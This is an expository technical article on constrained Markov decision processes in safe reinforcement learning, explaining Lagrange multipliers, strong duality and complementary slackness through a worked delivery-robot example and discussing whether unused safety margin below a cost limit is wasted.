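# The zero Lagrange multiplier on slack safety constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

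## How a constrained Markov decision process states a safety requirement

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions to collect reward while keeping some other quantity, such as collisions or money spent, under a limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, use CMDPs to state safety requirements. Such a requirement rules out behaviour that exceeds the limit, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to stay well below it. For example, someone who allows a robot 0.4 collisions per delivery would presumably prefer 0.1, yet the requirement doesn't include that preference.

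Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the CMDP the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning and credit it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that optimises one objective while keeping the others within inequality constraints. In the safety version, the constraints limit collisions and other harms instead of delays.

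The ingredients are mostly those of an ordinary Markov decision process. At each time step *t* the agent is in a state $s_t$, a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next, and it picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the policy is what training changes. Every step yields a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and, in a CMDP, also a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, for instance 1 on a step with a collision and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later steps less weight. Expected discounted reward and cost are then

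$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where *d* is the cost limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to raise the question about margin.

Discounting is somewhat questionable for safety costs because it gives later harm less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision on step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) defines total reward and total cost without a discount, over episodes (complete runs of the task) of at most 1,000 steps, although the programs it tests still use discounted targets to train their value functions. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan,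 Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discount. The reasoning about cost limits and Lagrange multipliers is the same with or without it.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has three routes to the same address. Route A earns a reward of 10 with 0.30 expected collisions per delivery, route B earns 8 with 0.10, and route C earns 5 with 0.01. The robot can also choose among the routes at random, with any probabilities. Each delivery is one episode, and the figures are totals for the whole trip, so no discounting is needed.

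Suppose the limit is 0.20. Route A alone exceeds it, and route B alone produces only half the allowed expected collisions. The robot does best by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B, which gives an expected reward of 9 and exactly 0.20 expected collisions. Such random choices are normal in CMDPs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the general rule that, with K constraints, an optimal policy needs to mix at most K + 1 deterministic policies, so at most two for a single limit.

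### The limit applies to an average

The requirement concerns only the average number of collisions per delivery, 0.20, or about 20 per hundred deliveries. Most deliveries have none, and some have one or more. The coin-tossing robot takes route A on half its trips. Route A alone is over the limit, but the policy still complies because the trips along B bring the average down. The appendix to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a constraint of this form does not guarantee a cost below *d* on every realised run. It adds that an expected cost can only be estimated in practice, since nobody can average over infinitely many runs.

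Tetteh and Fleming give an example with a limit of 25. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, so it easily meets the limit even though one episode in ten has a cost four times as high as the limit. They also found this gap between the average and the worst episodes in agents trained on Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, agents trained with an algorithm called constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19 overall, but 139 in their worst tenth of episodes. The figure of 139 is probably not typical, because it comes from three training runs of agents that barely did the task (a return of 2.9, where other algorithms reached about 25). It does show that agents can have an average cost well under the limit and still have episodes far above it.

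Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter requirements, including limits that must hold at every step, such as a cap on the torque in a robot arm, where exceeding the cap once can ruin the hardware. They also describe limits on the probability of failure. These fit the CMDP form because, if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, $J_C$ is essentially the discounted probability of failing. One machine may need several kinds of constraint at once. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a fuel constraint that applies at all times, a limit on expected CO2, and a chance constraint on wear and tear.

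One reason to constrain an average cost is that it can cover a whole trajectory. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is a more natural way to define safety than over particular states and actions, in applications from robot motion planning to finance. Averages are also much easier to handle mathematically. If an agent chooses randomly between two policies at the start, its expected cost is the average of their expected costs, weighted by the probability of choosing each. Worst-case costs don't combine this way.

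### Margin, slack and binding

The margin of a policy is the limit minus the policy's expected cost, $d - J_C(\pi)$. It is negative when the policy violates the limit. Fan and colleagues use the negative of this quantity, $J_C(\pi) - d$, and call it the constraint residual.

A constraint is slack if the optimal policy meets it with a positive margin, and binding if removing it would let the agent earn more reward. The robot's constraint is binding at a limit of 0.20, because without it the robot would always take route A and earn 10 instead of 9. If the limit is 0.40, the constraint is slack, because always taking route A earns the most reward and meets the limit with a margin of 0.10.

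Every policy has its own margin, but whether the constraint is slack or binding depends on the optimum. A robot that always takes route C under the limit of 0.20 has a margin of 0.19, yet the constraint is still binding because the best policy uses all of the allowance. If the limit is exactly 0.30, the constraint is neither slack nor binding, because route A leaves no margin but removing the limit would gain the robot nothing.

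### A price on cost

The standard way to solve the problem replaces the limit with a price. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and the Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward the agent gives up per unit of expected cost. Because λ*d* is the same for every policy, it cannot affect which policy comes out best. For a fixed λ the agent therefore faces an ordinary, unconstrained problem with reward $r-\lambda c$, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. The robot's routes look like this at different prices:

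| Route | Reward | Expected collisions | Net of price, λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 8.5 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 8 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 5 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Route A is best when the multiplier λ is 5, B when it is 20, and C when it is 40. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint, which is slightly loose because the penalty applies to every expected collision, including those the limit permits. A positive λ therefore gives the robot a reason to reduce collisions even when it is already within the limit, while a λ of zero gives it none. Complementary slackness requires the product of λ and the margin to be zero at the optimum, so the two cannot both be positive there.

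The size of a multiplier means little without the task's units. Tetteh and Fleming set λ by hand in their own controller, at roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for locomotion. The ranges differ because rewards run to tens in navigation tasks and thousands in locomotion tasks.

How high should the price be? Define the dual function as the best score any policy can reach at a given price,

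$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For every λ ≥ 0 this is at least as large as the best reward available within the limit. A policy that respects the limit has $J_C-d\le 0$, and subtracting λ times a number that is zero or negative can only raise its score or leave it alone. Each price thus gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; g(\lambda).$$

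For the robot with a limit of 0.20, *g* is 10 at λ = 0, 9.5 at λ = 5, 9 at λ = 10, and 10 at λ = 20. The lowest value, 9 at λ* = 10, equals the expected reward of the coin toss. This match between the two problems is called strong duality. Routes A and B tie at λ = 10, so the multiplier alone does not determine that the coin should be fair, and the proportions also depend on the limit. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied this Lagrangian approach for total expected cost, with discounted cost as a special case.

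### The training loop

In a realistic task nobody knows λ* beforehand. Primal-dual training looks for it by alternating two updates:

1. Policy step: change π so as to raise $J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$ at the current λ.
2. Multiplier step: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$, with a small step size η > 0.

The second line is gradient descent on the dual function, whose slope at λ is *d* minus the cost of the best policy for that λ. The update raises λ while the policy's cost is above *d* and lowers it while the cost is below *d*. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the robot for hitting things.

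The robot starts with a multiplier of λ = 0, a limit of 0.20 and a step size of η = 10. It takes route A, which exceeds the limit by 0.10, so λ rises by 1. After ten such rounds, λ is 10 and the two routes are tied. If λ rises any further, the robot switches to route B, which is below the limit, and λ starts to fall. With a limit of 0.40, the robot also starts on route A, but that route is already below the limit, so λ stays at zero.

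Rawat calls PPO-Lagrangian the dominant method in practice. It runs proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-improvement algorithm, on the penalised objective and updates the multiplier using an estimate of $J_C$, so sampling noise affects the multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier behaves like an integral controller, adding up past violations, and is prone to oscillate. Chow and colleagues add that the method makes a policy safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about the policies produced during training.

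Lagrangian methods are still used despite these drawbacks. In robotics research they are standard baselines, and *CSPO* (2026) compares against two of them on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In online advertising, the constraint limits how much money a bidder spends. According to *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2026), primal-dual algorithms commonly pace this spending by using the multiplier to scale each bid so that the budget lasts. Language model developers also use a version in which the policy is the model and the constraints concern qualities such as harmlessness. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the same standard update in this setting, which moves the multiplier in the direction of the violation and then projects it back to non-negative values.

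### Three views of unused margin

An advertiser who ends the day with unspent budget has usually missed some sales, but it is much less obvious that a robot has missed anything by having fewer collisions than its limit allows. People disagree about whether such margin is wasted, roughly according to which of these cases they have in mind.

On one view, any margin left below the cost limit is wasted. Fan and colleagues show that when every policy that maximises reward without the limit would break it, every optimal policy under the limit uses the full allowance. A policy with cost below the limit can then often earn more reward by using the rest of the allowance, provided that a small increase in cost comes with an increase in reward. They build an algorithm that deliberately raises the cost of an over-cautious policy towards the limit.

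The opposing view is that an agent can stay below the limit without being cautious. Under the limit of 0.40, the robot stays at 0.30 collisions because route A happens to earn the most reward. Its objective gives no credit for fewer collisions, but whoever set the limit may have meant it as the worst tolerable outcome and hoped for fewer.

Training might still produce a cautious policy, whatever the optimum looks like. A multiplier that reacts late might keep penalizing cost after the penalty is no longer needed. Fan and colleagues report that standard gradient-based methods often settle on policies whose cost is below the limit. But *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes oscillation and frequent violations to lag and sensitivity to parameters, so a late multiplier can evidently make a policy either too cautious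 or not cautious enough.

A small worked case in Rawat's survey hints that a policy can remain more cautious after training than its constraint requires. A simulated factory maximises profit under a carbon budget of 31.35, for which the optimal multiplier is 1.20. Training ended with a multiplier of 1.40, emissions of 28.44 and a profit of 178.4, compared with a possible 186.4. The evidence is weak because the standard error on emissions over ten training runs was 3.60, more than the 2.91 margin below the budget, and because the learned policy was deterministic, whereas the optimal one randomises. The carbon budget also binds, so the multiplier would have been positive even at the exact optimum.

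## Why a constraint that does not bind has a zero multiplier

Rawat's factory has a positive multiplier on carbon because its carbon budget binds. If the budget had been larger than what the factory emits when it maximises profit alone, the optimal multiplier would have been zero. One direction is easy to show. With a multiplier of zero, the agent ignores the cost and maximises reward, and if the resulting policy meets the limit, no other multiplier can do better. The harder direction is whether the limit could still reduce the reward of an optimal policy that stays strictly below it.

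In optimisation problems generally, a slack constraint can have a positive multiplier. Suppose the delivery robot may not choose between routes at random and the limit is 0.20. Only routes B and C comply, B is the better of the two, and it leaves a margin of 0.10. Without the limit, the robot would take route A and earn 2 more, so the constraint is both slack and binding. The dual function still reaches its minimum at λ = 10, but that minimum, 9, is now 1 more than the best reward the robot can get. The multiplier and the margin are both positive. The rule that either the multiplier or the margin must be zero therefore depends on the agent being able to mix policies at random, and on the mixture's reward and cost being weighted averages of those of the individual policies.

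### The constrained problem as a linear programme

Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not necessarily average their expected rewards and costs. Suppose the robot passes two junctions, each with a shortcut, and a collision happens exactly when it takes both. A policy that always takes the shortcuts has an expected cost of 1, and a policy that never takes them has an expected cost of 0. The policy halfway between takes each shortcut with probability 1/2, so it takes both with probability 1/4, and its expected cost is 1/4 instead of 1/2. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) gives a small example of the same problem, in which the reward is not concave in the policy's parameters and the permitted parameters do not form a convex set (a point between two permitted ones can break the limit).

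The standard remedy is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state *s* taking action *a*. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the benefit: the occupancy measure abstracts away the recursive structure of the return. Someone who knows the shares can forget the order of events, because

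$$J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both are weighted sums of the shares, with fixed weights, so both are linear in μ.

Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, since an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Write ρ(s′) for the probability of starting in state s′ and P(s′|s,a) for the probability of moving there from *s* after action *a*. The shares must then satisfy a flow condition for every state s′:

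$$\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

This is linear too. Finding the best μ ≥ 0 that satisfies the flow conditions and the cost limit means maximising a linear function under linear equations and inequalities, which is a linear programme. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, write out the same programme, apart from a constant factor and the direction of the inequality. They also give the way back from shares to a policy:

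$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

In states that the agent never visits, the denominator is zero and any action will do.

At the two junctions, averaging the occupancy measures of the two original policies gives a table in which the robot takes the first shortcut half the time. After taking it, the robot always takes the second. The formula turns this table into a policy that tosses a coin at the first junction and repeats its choice at the second, with an expected cost of 1/2, as it should be. (The state at the second junction has to include what the robot did at the first.)

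The delivery robot makes only one decision, so its occupancy measure consists of the probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ of the three routes. Its linear programme is to maximise $10p_A+8p_B+5p_C$ subject to $0.30p_A+0.10p_B+0.01p_C\le d$, with probabilities that are non-negative and sum to one.

For a finite problem, the set of all occupancy measures is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The programme has a variable for every state-action pair, so hardly anyone solves it directly for a realistic robot. Lu and colleagues use it only to analyse their algorithm, which never computes μ.

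### The return-cost frontier

The return-cost frontier gives the best reward available at each limit,

$$F(d)=\max_\pi\{J_R(\pi): J_C(\pi)\le d\}.$$

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, call it the perturbation function and derive strong duality from its shape. Take two limits $d_1$ and $d_2$, with best policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and any weight *w* between 0 and 1. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy has the weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures as its own. By linearity it earns exactly $wF(d_1)+(1-w)F(d_2)$, and its cost is at most $wd_1+(1-w)d_2$. The best policy at that intermediate limit does at least as well, so

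$$F\big(wd_1+(1-w)d_2\big)\;\ge\; wF(d_1)+(1-w)F(d_2).$$

A curve with this property is concave, which means it never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. Each additional unit of permitted cost therefore adds no more reward than the unit before. The robot's frontier starts at a cost of 0.01 with a reward of 5. Raising the permitted cost to 0.10 adds 3 to the reward, raising it from there to 0.30 adds 2, and raising it further adds nothing.

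Paternain and colleagues then apply a general theorem of convex analysis. With a single limit, a touching line is enough. At a point inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ be the slope of such a line at *d*. It can't be negative, since loosening a limit never lowers the best reward. Any policy π earns at most the frontier's value at its own cost, and the frontier lies under the line, so

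$$J_R(\pi)\;\le\;F\big(J_C(\pi)\big)\;\le\;F(d)+\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $J_R(\pi)-\lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)\le F(d)$. The left-hand side is the Lagrangian, and the inequality holds for every policy, so g(λ) ≤ F(d). Every multiplier also gives an upper bound on the best permitted reward, so g(λ) ≥ F(d). The two are therefore equal, which means the duality gap is zero and λ is an optimal multiplier. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* proves the converse, that every optimal multiplier is the slope of such a line.

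So λ* measures how much the optimal reward changes per unit of a small change in the limit. At a limit of 0.20, the robot's frontier has slope 10, so lowering the limit to 0.19 would reduce its reward by 0.1.

### Slater's condition

At the left-hand end of the frontier, the touching line might have to be vertical, and then no finite multiplier would work. Slater's condition rules this out by requiring that some policy stay strictly below the limit. This condition is usually easy to check. For example, *LOLLA* (2026), which uses a CMDP to choose data rates in a mobile network with a limit on transmission errors, notes that always choosing the lowest rate produces almost no errors. But a limit of zero collisions always fails the condition, because no policy can have fewer than zero.

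In a made-up example, a robot picks a speed *x* between 0 and 1, earns a reward of √x and has *x* expected collisions, and the limit on expected collisions is zero. The robot has to stand still and earn 0. For a multiplier λ of at least 1/2, its best penalised score is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no optimal multiplier exists. For problems with a fixed number of steps, *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) shows that feasibility alone closes the gap, while strict feasibility ensures that an optimal multiplier exists and satisfies complementary slackness.

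With finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight segments, and a finite multiplier exists even at its left-hand end. For the robot with a limit of 0.01, which only route C meets, every λ from about 33.3 upwards is optimal. Slater's condition would have put a ceiling on them. If a policy $\bar\pi$ meets the limit with margin ξ > 0, then

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{F(d)-J_R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

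At a limit of 0.20, route C has a margin of 0.19 and earns 4 less than the optimum, so λ* is at most about 21. Route B has a margin of 0.10 and earns 1 less, which gives a bound of 10, the exact value of λ*. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses the same bound with values scaled between 0 and 1, where it becomes one divided by the margin, so a safe policy with a large margin guarantees a moderate λ*.

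### Complementary slackness, line by line

Putting the optimal policy into that bound makes the numerator zero, so λ* can't be more than zero if that policy has any margin. The usual derivation reaches the same result and accounts for every step. *KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) presents this result for general problems, as one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that an optimum must satisfy. William Karush stated these conditions in a 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in the early 1950s without knowing of it.

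Let π* be an optimal policy, λ* an optimal multiplier and $m=d-J_C(\pi^*)$ the margin. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J_R(\pi^*) &= g(\lambda^*)\\
&=\max_\pi\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda^*(J_C(\pi)-d)\big]\\
&\ge J_R(\pi^*)-\lambda^*(J_C(\pi^*)-d)\\
&= J_R(\pi^*)+\lambda^* m\\
&\ge J_R(\pi^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from strong duality, and the second from the definition of the dual function. The third holds because a maximum over all policies is at least the value for any one of them. The fourth substitutes the margin m. The last holds because the dual problem requires λ* ≥ 0, and m ≥ 0 because π* meets the limit. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every inequality is an equality, and λ*m = 0.

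Thus λ* and the margin cannot both be positive, so a constraint with a positive margin has a zero multiplier. With several limits, the term λ*m becomes a sum of such products. The sum is zero and none of the products can be negative, so each product must be zero. A slack limit on collisions therefore has a zero multiplier however tight the limit on energy is. The same holds in schemes with a separate multiplier for each state, such as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), where the multiplier is zero in every state whose constraint is inactive.

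For the robot that may not toss coins, only the first line of the chain fails. The robot satisfies Slater's condition, since route B is strictly within the limit, but its set of policies isn't convex, so strong duality fails. Strong duality can also fail when the environment is uncertain and the agent has to plan for the worst case. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list a zero duality gap and complementary slackness among the consequences of Slater's condition in such problems. But *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem with a positive gap, which disappears when the range of possible transition probabilities shrinks to a single value. Slater's condition is apparently not enough there, because a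 policy has a different occupancy measure in each possible environment, so there is no single polytope in which to average them.

### Two cases

Complementary slackness requires at least one of the multiplier and the constraint's slack to be zero, but it does not determine which. That depends on the policies the agent would choose without any limit.

In the first case, some policy that maximises reward outright also meets the limit. Call it $\pi_r$. Its reward is g(0), because a price of zero leaves only the reward to maximise, and for every λ ≥ 0

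$$g(0)=J_R(\pi_r)\le F(d)\le g(\lambda).$$

No multiplier gives a lower dual value than zero does, so λ = 0 is optimal. This argument doesn't rely on mixing policies or on convexity, so it also holds for neural networks and for the robot without a coin to flip.

In the second case, every reward-maximising policy exceeds the limit. Here the theorem of Fan and colleagues applies, and every optimal policy uses the full allowance. Their proof assumes that the problem is finite, that some policy meets the limit, and that the agent may use any stationary policy, random ones included. Suppose, to the contrary, that an optimal policy π* has cost below *d*, and let $\pi_r$ be a policy that maximises reward without the limit. It must earn strictly more than π*, since otherwise π* would itself be a reward maximiser within the limit, and this case excludes those. Now mix their occupancy measures, with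 weight *w* on $\pi_r$. Any positive *w* raises the reward above that of π*, and the cost stays within the limit as long as

$$w\;\le\;\frac{d-J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi_r)-J_C(\pi^*)}.$$

The right-hand side is positive, so a permitted policy with more reward exists, and π* wasn't optimal after all.

For the robot at a limit of 0.20, starting from route B, the largest permitted weight on route A is 0.10/0.20, or one half, which gives the fair coin and the reward of 9. Every optimal multiplier is positive in this case too, because g(0) is the highest reward available without a limit, and no permitted policy reaches it.

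The choice of policies matters in the second case. Fan and colleagues extend their theorem to parameterised policies, such as neural networks, provided the class contains a policy as good as the best constrained policy overall. Even then, the result covers only the global optimum, and training can stop at a local optimum inside the limit. A class of deterministic policies will usually fail the condition, but *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a zero duality gap for deterministic policies under a non-atomicity assumption, which means, roughly, that no single outcome in the environment has positive probability. A policy can then base its choices on random variation in the environment instead of randomising its own actions. For example, a robot that notes the exact temperature at departure could take route A on the colder half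 of days and route B on the warmer half.

### The robot's multiplier at different limits

| Cost limit *d* | Best policy | Reward | Margin | Optimal multiplier λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | B on 4 trips in 9, otherwise C | 6.33 | 0 | about 33.3 |
| 0.10 | B | 8 | 0 | any from 10 to about 33.3 |
| 0.20 | A and B equally often | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.30 | A | 10 | 0 | any from 0 to 10 |
| 0.40 | A | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

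The multipliers are slopes of the frontier. From route C to route B, the reward rises by 3 and the cost by 0.09, so the slope is 33.3. From B to A, the reward rises by 2 and the cost by 0.20, so the slope is 10. To the right of A the frontier is flat, so the slope is zero. At a limit of 0.40, the dual function is 10 + 0.10λ for small λ. Any positive λ raises this function, which is to be minimized, so zero is the only optimal multiplier.

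The frontier has corners at 0.10 and 0.30, and many lines touch it at each corner. With a limit of 0.30, the dual function equals 10 for every λ from 0 to 10. The robot takes route A for each of these values and uses the whole allowance, though route B ties with route A at λ = 10. A multiplier of zero therefore does not prove that a constraint is slack, although a strictly positive optimal multiplier proves that every optimal policy uses the whole allowance.

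Economists call the value of slightly loosening a limit its shadow price, and at a corner this can differ from the multiplier. Loosening the limit of 0.30 would not increase the robot's reward, although tightening it would reduce the reward by 10 per unit. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that any multiplier is an upper bound on the shadow price in such problems, and recommends the smallest one as the estimate. An algorithm that finished with λ = 7 at this limit would have found a valid optimal multiplier, but the value of loosening the limit would still be zero.

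A limit chosen without knowing the frontier will almost never fall exactly on a corner, because a finite problem has only finitely many corners. But an engineer might well measure the collision rate of the existing robot and require a new one to do no worse. If the existing robot takes route A, the limit would be exactly 0.30.

### What the penalty does below the limit

A fixed positive λ penalizes collisions even when the agent is below the limit. At λ = 10 and a limit of 0.20, moving from route A to route B lowers the robot's expected collisions by 0.20, which reduces the penalty by 2. Half of that reduction is for collisions that the limit would have allowed.

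The robot still gains nothing overall from route B, because B also earns 2 less reward. After the penalty, A scores 10 − 3 = 7 and B scores 8 − 1 = 7, so at the optimal multiplier the lost reward exactly cancels the credit for the margin. Route C has even more margin but scores only 4.9, because it gets 0.9 more credit than B but earns 3 less reward.

This tie is typical of limits that bind. The chain of inequalities above implies that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often has to happen. Maximising the Lagrangian is an unconstrained problem, so some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum. The constrained problem often has only random solutions, and these must maximise the Lagrangian too, so they tie with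 the deterministic policy. In the paper's example, an agent moves among three places and must spend as much time as possible in one while spending at least a third of its time in each of the other two. The optimal multipliers are both 1, which makes every place equally rewarding, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, even one that stays in the same place forever.

Training methods can remove such ties by adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting randomly. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses one to make the policy change smoothly with λ, and bounds the reward loss and the constraint violation in terms of the multiplier's distance from the dual optimum. If the robot chose each route with a probability proportional to exp(score/0.5), at λ = 10 it would choose A and B equally often and C on about 0.7 per cent of trips. Its expected collisions would be 0.199,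 just inside the limit of 0.20.

With some penalties, the robot does stop getting credit once the margin is large enough. Lu and colleagues train with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term of strength β. Differentiating their objective shows that the effective weight on each unit of cost is λ − β × margin, or zero once the margin exceeds λ/β. With λ = 10 and β = 100, the robot would get no credit for any margin beyond 0.10.

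At λ = 0, reducing expected collisions never raises the ordinary Lagrangian. Suppose the robot discovers a safer variant of route A that earns the same reward of 10 with only 0.05 expected collisions. Under the limit of 0.40, both versions are optimal, and the robot has no reason to prefer the safer one. Which one it learns depends on accidents of training, such as which it tries first. Any positive λ would make it prefer the safer version.

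If the limit is 0.20 instead, the quieter variant still meets it and still earns the maximum reward, so λ* is still zero. But the original route A, with 0.30 expected collisions, also maximises the Lagrangian when the multiplier is zero. An agent that took λ* = 0 from the dual problem and maximised the Lagrangian could therefore choose route A and violate the limit. Primal-dual training would raise the multiplier for a while when expected collisions exceeded the limit, which would be enough to move the robot to the quieter route.

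### Neural policies and small duality gaps

Paternain and colleagues also show how much of strong duality survives when a neural network represents the policy. They suppose that the network can imitate any policy closely, so that in every state the differences between the two sets of action probabilities add up to at most ε. Small errors could build up over a long run, but the two occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. It follows that the optimal dual value over networks is no higher than the true optimum F(d), and falls short of it by at most

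$$\big(B_R+\lambda_\varepsilon B_C\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest possible reward and cost in one step and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. If the two bounds and the multiplier are all 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.2, in a problem where the return can be as high as 100. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 20, which is of little use.

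They tested the theory on a small grid where an agent could reach its goal over a safe bridge or take a shorter route over an unsafe one. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly for each value of the multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step for each value instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. Coarser policies, which treated neighbouring squares as one, had larger gaps, and with the coarsest the agent couldn't learn the task. These results agree with the theory, though a grid with two bridges is an easy test.

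Real networks probably don't satisfy the assumption. Paternain and colleagues concede that the networks in use generally output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they can't imitate every policy. This is a particular problem for mixing, as when a robot should pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. One mean and one variance can't represent that policy, and the average of the two directions leads into the obstacle.

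Fortunately, one part of complementary slackness needs no assumption about the network. For any λ ≥ 0, the dual value g(λ) is at least the Lagrangian of any policy in the class, so for every policy π that meets the limit

$$\lambda\,\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)\;\le\;g(\lambda)-J_R(\pi).$$

The multiplier times the margin is at most the gap between the dual value and the policy's own reward. When the gap is zero, the product must also be zero, which is complementary slackness again. The robot without a coin reaches this bound at a limit of 0.20, where its multiplier of 10 times its margin of 0.10 equals its duality gap of 1.

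If training ends with a gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.10, then λ is at most 2. This happens to the robot on route A under the limit of 0.40 if its multiplier is stuck at 2, since g(2) is 10.2 and the reward is 10. A multiplier of 2 is too low to move the robot to route B, which would take more than 10, but it would be enough to make the robot choose the quieter variant of route A. The inequality also limits the margin when the multiplier is known. With λ = 10 and a gap of 0.2, a policy can have a margin of at most 0.02.

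In practice, g(λ) is hard to compute because it is the best score of any policy in the class. A learning algorithm may find only a lower score, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Paternain and colleagues assume that the algorithm comes within some δ of the maximum, so δ has to be added to the apparent gap. With an apparent gap of 0.2, a margin of 0.10 and a δ of 0.3, the multiplier could be as high as (0.2 + 0.3)/0.10 = 5.

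## The case that unused safety margin is waste

When a safety limit is slack, its optimal multiplier is zero, so an agent gains nothing by reducing its cost further. Some researchers think safety requirements should work this way. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. They argued in part that there is generally a point past which reducing the cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer", and that the cost limit marks this point.

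The passage is only a few sentences long and explains why they preferred constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent balances several goals with no standard equivalent of a limit on any of them. It gives no example, but the argument clearly fits some hazards. A motor that overheats at 120 degrees is hardly safer at 60 than at 80. The argument fits collisions less well, because preventing a collision reduces harm even if the limit would have allowed it.

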